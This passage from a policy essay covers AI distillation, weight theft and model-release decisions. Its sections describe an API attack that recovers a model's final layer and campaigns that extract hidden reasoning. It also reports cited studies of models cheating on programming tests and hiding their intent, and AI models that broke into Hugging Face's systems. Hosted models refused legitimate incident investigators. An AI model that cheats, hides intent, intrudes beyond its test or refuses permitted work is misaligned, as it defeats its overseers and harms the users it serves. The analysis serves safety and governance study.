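AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, of which s1 solved 17 and its starting model solved 8. Two of the nine extra solutions came from making the model continue reasoning when it would have stopped early. Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 training examples from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool raised the score only to 11 problems. Training on the whole pool raised it to 16, only one more than the chosen examples gave without the extra reasoning.

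Distillation also worked better than reproducing the training method, at least for a model of this size. When DeepSeek applied its own reinforcement learning to the same base model, the model reached only 47% on AIME.

These results are easy to overstate because they depended mostly on the starting model's existing abilities. Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, and it already solved 84% of MATH-500. *LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the starting model by fine-tuning two generations of Qwen models of the same size on 817 examples. The newer model reached 57% on AIME and the older one about 10%. Training on a thousand traces therefore seems to help a model use knowledge it already has, but cannot add much to that knowledge.

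A small set of traces is unlikely to give a weak model expert knowledge of viruses. But strong open-weight models are free to download, and someone who starts with one may need very few outputs to improve its reasoning about any subject it has already learned.

### Recovering some of the weights

Distillation imitates a model's behaviour, but ordinary queries can also reveal some of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the complete final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20.

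The attack rests on some simple linear algebra. A model's final layer multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a table of weights *W* to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary, so

*z* = *W* · *g*(*x*),

where *g*(*x*) is the internal list for prompt *x*. The vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens, but if *h* is 1,024, every possible list of scores is a combination of the same 1,024 patterns. Someone who collects more than 1,024 full lists can count the independent patterns and so find *h*, the model's width. Splitting the collected lists into those patterns then gives *W* itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

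The widths were 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Carlini and colleagues also found the exact width of the much more widely used gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost under $2,000 in queries.

That layer is a small part of a large model. In a model the size of GPT-3, it would hold 12,288 × 50,257 weights, which is about 618 million, or 0.35% of the total 175 billion. Nobody can run a model from that fraction of its weights, and the method doesn't reach the layers underneath. A rival mostly learns the model's width, which helps it guess the model's size.

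OpenAI's interface had made the attack cheap by combining two features. It returned probabilities for the few most likely tokens, and it let customers raise or lower the chance of any token. The researchers could therefore raise each token's chance in turn until it appeared among those few. They told the affected companies before publishing. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces, and OpenAI stopped customers from combining the two features in this way.

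Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta found the same leak independently and published *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* the same month. They observed that the patterns act as a signature, which honest customers could use to detect that a provider had quietly replaced its model.

### Withholding at the interface

A host can decide how much of each output to send. Hiding token probabilities doesn't affect most users, who only want the text, but it hinders researchers who measure how confident a model is or whether its confidence is justified. OpenAI has given chat customers probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each step, and o1's interface returned none when the model launched.

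OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces and instead showed a summary written by a model. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), it gave three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage, and keeping the traces useful for monitoring. For monitoring, OpenAI hoped to read the raw traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. It thought this would work only if it did not train the model to make its traces polite or compliant, and it did not want to show customers traces from a model without that training.

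Other companies were more open at first. Anthropic showed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and Google showed the reasoning of the experimental model that s1 learned from. Both switched to showing summaries in May. But DeepSeek published R1 with its full reasoning visible, so hiding traces protects only the abilities in which a teacher model surpasses the best open model.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that summaries are meant to make stolen transcripts less useful for training. The company also runs classifiers that look for attempts to extract reasoning. Blocking most attempts isn't enough, though. Anthropic describes a laboratory that tried more than 12,000 requests to see which would expose Claude's reasoning. The great majority failed, but the laboratory then used the successful ones on a larger scale.

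Independent researchers also found weaknesses. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that an August 2026 paper described how they had recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July. The researchers reported the problem and could no longer make the attacks work after the companies responded.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send, slow a large campaign much more effectively than a small one. Suppose a host allows each account 100 exchanges a day, a limit that would already annoy many programmers. Collecting 800,000 examples, as DeepSeek did for its distilled models, would take 100 accounts 80 days, while a single account could collect s1's 1,000 examples in ten days.

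The limit on each account also does little if one organisation can open thousands of accounts, so hosts check identities. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some of its advanced models. Anthropic asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and bans accounts whose holders don't provide it. These checks turn away some legitimate users who lack suitable documents or don't want to hand them over.

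None of these measures makes distillation impossible. Commey writes an adversary's rate of finding a substitute as

λ = λ₀ + *k* · *e*,

where λ₀ is the rate without any effort, *e* is the adversary's effort and *k* is how much each unit of effort achieves. Hiding outputs and checking identities lower *k*, which lengthens the average wait. But an adversary puts in more effort when the model is worth more, so the same controls will probably buy less time for a better model.

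### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation in February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote to a US House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

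In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic's September report gave higher counts and accused seven companies, including SenseTime.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
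|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no total | – |
| Z.AI | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Not every exchange with a model becomes a training example. Anthropic says that Z.AI used most of its traffic over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and that Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary development work. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' requests to Claude, presenting Claude's answers as their own models' work, and saving at least some of the results for training. Some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the division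 of exchanges between companies may be imprecise.

OpenAI published its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). The activity began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests designed to extract hidden reasoning. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* adds that OpenAI later found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts. OpenAI believed that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but wasn't sure that all the users belonged to one group. It also said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

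The US government went further than either company on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the country's cyber defence agency issued a joint advisory against six Chinese companies. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development strategy.

#### What the companies and Beijing answered

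The accused companies have said little. None of the three named in February had responded when TechInformed published its account. Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation but declined to comment on the September advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI did not immediately reply to the Associated Press.

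China's commerce ministry defended the accused, calling the accusations groundless and a pretext for monopoly. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is common practice everywhere, including in the United States. That is true, but the complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service.

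The ministry also accused the Americans of double standards. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which the company defends as fair use. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Chen and Zhang write for Chinese state media, and Anthropic has since accused SenseTime as well.

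#### How much distillation explains

The volumes are large enough to matter. The count for Alibaba is nearly 190 times the number of examples DeepSeek used for its distilled models, and even the 150,000 exchanges alleged against DeepSeek in February are 150 times the number of examples s1 needed. Anthropic says it found significant gains in its own research from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it published no scores.

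But nobody outside the accused companies knows which exchanges went into training, or how good the models would have been without them. The obvious test is to train the same model with and without the exchanges, which only those companies could do.

Kimi K3 shows how uncertain the link can be. Caixin Global (2026) reports the advisory's claim that Moonshot trained it partly on "significant Claude Fable 5 data", but Anthropic's September report describes Moonshot's traffic as going overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models. The spike of 16,000 requests that OpenAI detected came more than a week after Kimi K3 became available on 16 July, so it cannot have shaped the version customers were already using. None of this clears Moonshot, because fine-tuning is quick and earlier traffic could have contributed.

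When American officials first made claims about Kimi K3 in July, researchers complained that the officials had offered no evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The September disclosures provided some evidence of extraction, but none of its effect on the model.

DeepSeek gave a more detailed answer to an older accusation, that it had trained R1 on OpenAI's reasoning. It told the reviewers of its R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, that it had not done so, though its base model had learned from web pages that may contain text by OpenAI models. The answer is plausible because other laboratories had by then obtained strong results with the same kind of reinforcement learning.

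Just Security cites a Brookings Institution judgement that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories approach American performance with far less computing power. A partial explanation seems right, because the 2025 experiments suggest that training on another model's outputs can quickly improve a strong base model, but someone still has to build that base model. Chinese companies have published several of the best base models.

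#### Whether restricting one model helps

Distillation may transfer dangerous abilities even if nobody asks the teacher model about them. Anthropic reports that in its own tests, a student model could gain biological or cyber capabilities from exchanges that contained little about either subject, because better reasoning helps in every subject. The teacher's safeguards did not transfer. This finding matters to anyone who withholds weights for safety reasons, but outsiders can't yet check it.

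Narrow safeguards appear to protect the field they cover. Anthropic says that Fable's cyber filters spoiled Z.AI's attempt to collect hacking examples, and that Z.AI then switched to models from Anthropic and another American laboratory that Z.AI considered less guarded. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use.

Yet according to Ruberry, Anthropic warned at the end of September that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability. If both statements are right, restricting Mythos kept its outputs away from rivals but did not preserve its lead for long. Z.AI could have closed the gap through its own research, outputs from less restricted models, or both.

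Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) expects government measures to have limited effect, because much of the material used for distillation comes from a profitable unauthorised market that also serves ordinary Chinese programmers, students and academics. He thinks penalties against particular companies are more promising, but notes that the US government dropped a plan to blacklist over 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, because it wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

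### What hidden reasoning costs outside researchers

Reasoning traces are also some of the best evidence of what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. For two common ways of cheating, a monitor that read the traces caught 95% of cases, while one that saw only the model's actions caught 60%. If a company shows only summaries, outsiders can't run this kind of check and have to trust that the summaries leave out nothing important. Customers also pay for hidden tokens they can't read.

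One reply is that the traces are less revealing than they look. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints in questions and examined cases where a model had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of those cases, and R1 in 39%. This weakens the objection only slightly, because outsiders could repeat the test on R1, whose traces are public, but cannot find out how unreliable a hidden trace is.

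OpenAI's argument about monitoring is better. If customers read every reasoning trace, a company has a strong incentive to train the model to produce presentable ones, and Baker and colleagues found that penalizing a model for stating bad intentions can teach it to hide them while it continues to cheat. Hiding the traces from customers may therefore help keep the traces faithful to the model's reasoning. But this argument doesn't justify withholding them from researchers, whose reading puts no such pressure on training.

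A company can give selected researchers access to a model's reasoning traces under agreement. OpenAI did this in 2025 when it let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, read GPT-5's reasoning during an evaluation. This gives away little to rivals, but the company chooses who gets access and on what terms. Publishing samples would reach more people, and OpenAI published a few complete traces when it announced o1. Researchers would learn more from a large random sample than from a few traces the company picked. But a public sample of a thousand traces would be as large as the set that s1 used to train its student.

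## What withholding costs others, and when to end it

When a company withholds reasoning traces, weights, data or code from rivals, researchers lose them too. This most affects scientists, outside evaluators, defenders, and anyone who depends on one company for access. A developer can reduce most of these losses without publishing the withheld part, and can publish it once the reason for withholding it no longer applies.

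### Scientists

In autumn 2019, between the last two stages of the GPT-2 release, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers about which parts of their work they should have to share (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They wrote to 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least some questions. Of these, 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought so about the trained model. The survey also found that 59% supported reviewing work before publication if it had some chance of causing harm.

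These answers are weaker support for publishing the method and keeping the weights than they seem, because the question was about what researchers must always share. Someone who rejects a strict duty to share the model may still think that researchers usually should. Scientists also lose more now when a developer withholds the weights. In 2019, two students could rebuild the largest GPT-2 with donated computing, but no comparable group could retrain today's largest models from a description.

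Hosted access cannot easily make up for some of the loss. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on how models work internally and how to make them safe needs direct access to the weights. Hosting also makes experiments harder to repeat. Toh and Jain count the power to update or retire a hosted model as a safety advantage, but a scientist who used the old version can then no longer check the result. A host could reduce this problem by keeping old versions available to researchers for a stated number of years.

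Agreements with vetted researchers, like those OpenAI made for GPT-2, also make up for part of the loss, but they let a company deny access to its critics. Such agreements would be more credible if someone outside the company chose the researchers and the company couldn't veto what they published.

#### Small models as stand-ins

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, October 2025) proposes that governments require each leading laboratory to publish a small "analogue" of every frontier model it releases. The analogue would have 0.5% to 5% as many weights as the original, a similar architecture and the same training data, and the laboratory would then distil the original into it. Within one to three months of releasing the original, the laboratory would have to publish the analogue's weights, a general description of the data and enough documentation to repeat the training.

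They estimate that an analogue with 8 billion weights would cost about $93,000, including $70,000 to train it from scratch. That looks too low if the analogue trains on the same data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token. If each processor performs 400 trillion operations a second, the estimate's 5,700 processor-hours would cover about 170 billion tokens. The first Apertus model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which would cost roughly $6 million at the same prices, an amount a frontier laboratory could still afford.

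The proposal depends on findings from small models also holding for large ones. In one experiment, led by a co-author of the proposal, researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behaviour in a model with 0.5 billion weights. They then suppressed the trigger almost every time with a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. When they translated the vector for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, it cut the trigger's success rate in those models from nearly 100% to under 5%. Another group moved steering vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion.

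These results are promising, but the largest jump in size was eightfold, while an analogue would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its original. An analogue is also least useful for studying an ability that only the large model has, and that ability may be the reason for withholding the large model.

If the analogue has the ability, publishing it may be dangerous. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the permitted range would be 14 billion to 140 billion weights. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight distilled model was just under 5% of R1's size but did nearly as well on school competition mathematics. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security evaluation before release, but they don't say what a laboratory should do if even the smallest permitted analogue fails it. I think the proposal works best for models that a laboratory withholds mainly for commercial reasons.

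### Checking claims about a withheld part

An evaluator with hosted access can measure how well a model performs, count its refusals and try to bypass its safeguards. According to Tse and colleagues, such tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, because a better prompt or some extra training might reveal something worse. They add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. An evaluator who can modify the weights gets a better estimate of what a thief could do with them.

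What an evaluator needs therefore depends on the claim.

| Developer's claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The public version refuses dangerous requests | Ordinary hosted access |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Access with the filters off, and preferably permission to fine-tune |
| The safeguards would survive a theft | The weights, or supervised experiments on a copy |
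| The training data left out a dangerous subject | The data, or the filter and a record of what it removed |
| The model that passed the tests is the one in service | A way to identify the exact version |

Most of these checks don't require publication. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, assess the models' behaviour. They committed to publishing their own report. But a company still decides what it shows its evaluators. Özcan and colleagues complained in 2025 that outsiders could not verify whether developers followed their own safety frameworks, or whether the frameworks worked.

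Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has worked on how to identify which version of a system is in use. In 2026 SpaceXAI invited Tang to help publish the recommendation engine behind X's "For You" feed. Tang warned that publishing the running weights alone could create a risk of fraud, presumably because people could privately test posts until they found ones the engine would promote. Publishing the weights alone also would not prove which version was in use. But without the weights, readers who study the engine's code still can't tell whether it produces the feed they see.

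Tang's remedy for AI models in general has three parts:

1. The developer publishes a hash of each version it puts into service. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one.
2. It runs its safety tests in a protected area of a processor, which keeps a complete record that nobody can alter.
3. It deposits an identical copy of the model and commits in advance to a condition for publishing it, for example that public models already pose at least as much of every risk it tracks.

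Until then, the developer could show that a particular model produced a particular answer by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

A hash reveals almost nothing about the weights, so a developer has little reason not to publish one. But customers can't inspect the file on the host's servers, so they also need a way to confirm that the hash belongs to the model answering them. Tang suggests running the model so that the same input always produces the same output, which would let an evaluator replay a test. The deposited copy is riskier than the hash because it gives thieves another target. None of these measures shows that the developer chose good tests.

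### Defenders and the Hugging Face break-in

Defenders can lose access to the best models just when they need them. This happened to Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test of their hacking ability. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the models got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the company processes datasets. This let the models run code on one of its machines. From there, they collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the break-in.

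The staff then used AI agents to read the whole log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried hosted models, but the work required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

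Hugging Face did not name the models at first, but its later report said that Anthropic's Opus and Fable had refused "a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Anthropic had good reason to keep its filters strict. The US government had blocked distribution of Fable 5 in June after reports that people had got round its cyber safeguards (Forlini, 2026).

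The staff switched to Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, then about a month old, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says the agents did in hours what would usually take days. Because the model ran in-house, the attack data and the credentials in it also never left the company.

Even with this help, the evidence was hard to interpret. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, writes on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, that the log was full of the agents' monologues and test code that looked like malware. The team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't reliably tell the test code from real malware.

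#### What the incident shows

People drew different lessons from the incident. David Sacks argued that American companies have no reason to restrict tasks that Chinese models perform easily. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that defenders need open models because attackers ignore guardrails. As Forlini points out, Delangue's business is built on open models. Hugging Face was more cautious in its own disclosure, writing that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

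Sacks has a point about reading attack logs. An attacker could also download GLM-5.2, so refusing to read a log probably hindered defenders more than attackers. The argument is weaker for finding new flaws, because the best hosted models were still several months ahead of the open ones at that task.

Commey cautions that the incident does not show that hosted access caused the break-in or that publishing weights would have prevented it. We don't know how much GLM-5.2 contributed, because nobody compared several models on the same log. Nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse legitimate investigators, or how long it takes to get an exception. Hugging Face also has the staff and computers to run large models, which a hospital or water company usually lacks.

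The filters were the immediate obstacle. Anthropic could have relaxed them for a customer it had identified, and so helped with the analysis without publishing any weights. But Hugging Face would still have had to send its attack data and credentials to another company. It avoided that only because somebody had published a good enough model.

#### Preparing for the next one

Commey suggests two ways to prepare. A defender can test a model in advance, which need not be a public one, and keep it on its own machines. Or the provider can offer an emergency mode to responders it has already identified, with access limited to one case, a log that nobody can secretly alter and a review afterwards. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme.

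Lee prefers the self-hosted model and says an exception process is no substitute for it. That is good advice for organisations that can afford one. For others, an emergency mode may be the only realistic option, but it works only if the provider can recognise the right people during a break-in. The intruders at Hugging Face were collecting credentials, and might have used them to request emergency access themselves. Commey therefore wants providers to test whether the mode would resist stolen credentials.

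### Power and profit

A host can abuse its control over a model even if the weights stay safe. Commey warns that the host may spy on users, unfairly deny some of them access, censor answers or suddenly withdraw the service, and a government may use its influence over the host for political ends.

The host also profits from restriction whether or not it makes anyone safer, through subscriptions, data about how people use the model, and customers who can't easily leave. Commey describes a laboratory's private goal as maximising

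π − χ*J*,

where π is its profit, *J* is the harm its policy allows, and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory itself bears. Suppose that restriction brings a profit of 50 and allows harm of 30, because many defenders go without the model, while release brings a profit of 40 and allows harm of 10. A laboratory that bears a fifth of the harm compares 50 − 6 = 44 with 40 − 2 = 38 and restricts the model. If it bore all the harm, it would compare 20 with 30 and release it.

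Supporters of restriction can reply that open release has private motives too. If we swap the two policies in the example, the same laboratory releases a model it should have withheld. Commey notes that a company may publish weights to attract developers, set a technical standard or undercut a rival's paid product, while misuse harms other people. Meta has acknowledged that it benefits from wide adoption of its open models. A company's preference is therefore poor evidence for either policy.

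Shevlane proposed letting someone other than the host decide who gets access. Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes or an international standards body to make that decision. This would stop a company from using safety as a pretext for turning away competitors, but it would give the same power to an official body, which may have its own reasons to refuse people.

The researchers in the 2019 survey rated how much they trusted various bodies with advanced AI, on a scale from 0 to 3. Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Respondents working in the United States gave the US military 0.73. Zhang and colleagues note that the most trusted bodies played a relatively small part in managing AI. The ratings predate most of today's hosted models, but they suggest that researchers would accept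 decisions about access more readily from a scientific body than from a military one.

### Why the two decisions are unequal

A developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot recall them once published, so it has reason to wait when it is unsure, provided it will learn something by waiting.

Suppose that publication would bring benefits worth *V* over the model's useful life, and that each month of delay loses *b* of them. There is a probability *p* that publication would also cause harm *H*, and *m* months of testing would show for certain whether it would. The expected value of publishing now is *V* − *pH*. If the developer waits, it publishes only when the tests find no danger, which is worth (1 − *p*)(*V* − *mb*). Waiting is better when

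*p*(*H* − *V*) > (1 − *p*)*mb*.

With *V* = 48, *b* = 2, *H* = 200 and *p* = 5%, the left side is 7.6. The right side is 5.7 for a three-month wait and 11.4 for six months, and the two sides are equal at four months. So the developer should wait if it can get the answer within four months. If the tests would provide no new information, waiting would lose those months of benefits without improving its decision.

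The losses from waiting can be permanent too. If an attacker exploits a flaw that an excluded defender would have found, publishing later does not undo the attack. A developer who can always publish later also has no deadline for deciding, so a temporary restriction can easily outlast its usefulness, as it did with the largest GPT-2.

### What should reopen the decision

To avoid this, a developer can write down at the start whom it expects to delay, for how long, and what defenders will do in that time. Commey recommends also recording each group's chance of getting a substitute, with and without release, and the evidence for how well each group could use the model. He suggests reopening the decision when certain events occur, without waiting for the next generation of models. The table lists those events and a few others.

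| Event | Why it matters | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a comparable model | Attackers who can run it no longer need the withheld one | Publish, unless the withheld model is still better at something dangerous |
| The weights leak | The thief, and perhaps everyone, has a copy | Give defenders access at once, then find out how far the copy has spread |
| Running costs fall sharply | More people can use existing open models, and more could use this one | Estimate the delays again |
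| People remove a similar model's safeguards | Safeguards may deter fewer casual misusers than expected | Test this model's safeguards again before publishing |
| Defences are in place | The time has served its purpose | Publish |
| Defences are overdue | More time may not help | Find the cause, then help defenders or end the restriction |

A fall in running costs is the hardest of these to interpret. It makes withholding less effective, because more attackers can afford to run a substitute, but it also makes publication riskier, because more of them could run the published model. Which effect is larger depends on how good the substitutes are.

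The developer also has to watch for changes to its own model. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. A model that was harmless as a chatbot may become dangerous once it can run programs on its own.

### Proposals for tiered release

Two proposals from 2026 sort models into tiers so that developers don't have to argue each case from the beginning. Tse and colleagues ask whether a developer should publish a model's weights, while Toh and Jain ask who should be allowed to use a given kind of AI system.

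| | Tse and colleagues | Toh and Jain |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Green, yellow, red | Learning, Exploration, Frontier |
| Criteria | Where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after tampering, how well society can cope | Capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record |
| Who decides | Mainly the developer | Preferably an independent evaluation body |
| Least dangerous tier | Publish the weights | Publish the weights; anonymous use is acceptable |
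| Middle tier | Staged or restricted release | Registration and monitoring that increase with capability |
| Most dangerous tier | Suspend the release | Vetted organisations only; no public weights |

Toh and Jain put a system in the highest tier that any one criterion indicates, so a fairly weak model that can act for long periods without supervision could end up in the top tier. This rule is cautious and easy to apply. But their criteria don't include whether people can already download an equally capable model, so they give no clear reason to lift a restriction that has stopped working. For example, Kimi K3 would probably belong in the top tier even though anyone can already download it.

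Tse and colleagues handle changing circumstances better. They compare each release with existing models and allow that a model too dangerous to release one year may become acceptable later if society's defences improve. This flexibility leaves more to the judgement of developers such as Z.AI, which want to release their models.

Özcan and colleagues proposed access tiers in 2025, with openness depending on demonstrated safety. They said the main obstacle to any such scheme is that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Toh and Jain would like an international body to set the tiers, as the Internet Engineering Task Force sets technical standards for the internet. Companies follow those standards largely because their products wouldn't work together otherwise. A company that ignored the access tiers would face no such penalty and might gain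 customers.

### A sample memorandum

A hypothetical laboratory has trained Kestrel, a model that finds and repairs flaws in the software that controls water and power plants. On 1 March the laboratory records the following decision, in which the chances of a substitute are calculated assuming a constant rate of success, as in Commey's model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Danger | Attacks on plants before their operators install patches |
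| Published | A paper on the general method, test results, a hash of the weights, and a small model trained without material on industrial systems |
| Hosted | The full model with cyber filters for everyone, and without them for 40 vetted software makers and plant operators |
| Withheld | The full weights, details of the last training stage, and the unpatched flaws found in testing |
| Average wait for a substitute | States 2 months; opportunists 6 months; defenders outside the vetted group 9 months |
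| Chance of a substitute within 6 months | States 95%; opportunists 63%; defenders outside the vetted group 49% |
| Work for defenders | Tested patches for the 50 worst flaws by 1 June, installed at 70% of plants by 1 September |
| Outside checks | One evaluator may fine-tune a copy on the laboratory's servers; three university groups may study its internal activity |
| Emergency access | Responders who registered in advance get the unfiltered model within an hour |
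| Events that reopen the decision | An open model that finds 80% as many flaws; a leak; running costs down by half; patches finished, or a month late |
| Fixed review | On 1 September the laboratory publishes the weights or gives public reasons and a new date |

By these estimates, the restriction delays the excluded defenders longer than any attacker. The laboratory can justify the restriction only if the vetted group's patches reach plants without access to Kestrel, so the target for installing patches matters more than the number of flaws found. The laboratory must make a decision at the fixed review, but the weights are not published automatically, because a missed meeting should not cause an irreversible release.

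Suppose another company publishes a model on 20 May that finds 85% as many flaws as Kestrel but rarely writes a working patch. Opportunists now have much of the ability the laboratory wanted to deny them, while the excluded defenders still lack a good repair tool. The laboratory should immediately offer Kestrel's repair function to many more operators. It could still withhold the full weights for now, because the flaws that only Kestrel finds may be the most dangerous ones.

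By 1 September, operators have installed the patches at only 40% of the plants. If they plan to patch the rest during a scheduled shutdown in November, the laboratory has a good reason to extend the restriction until December. If they have no such plan, three more months are unlikely to protect the remaining plants, and the laboratory would do better to spend the money on engineers who can help install the patches.
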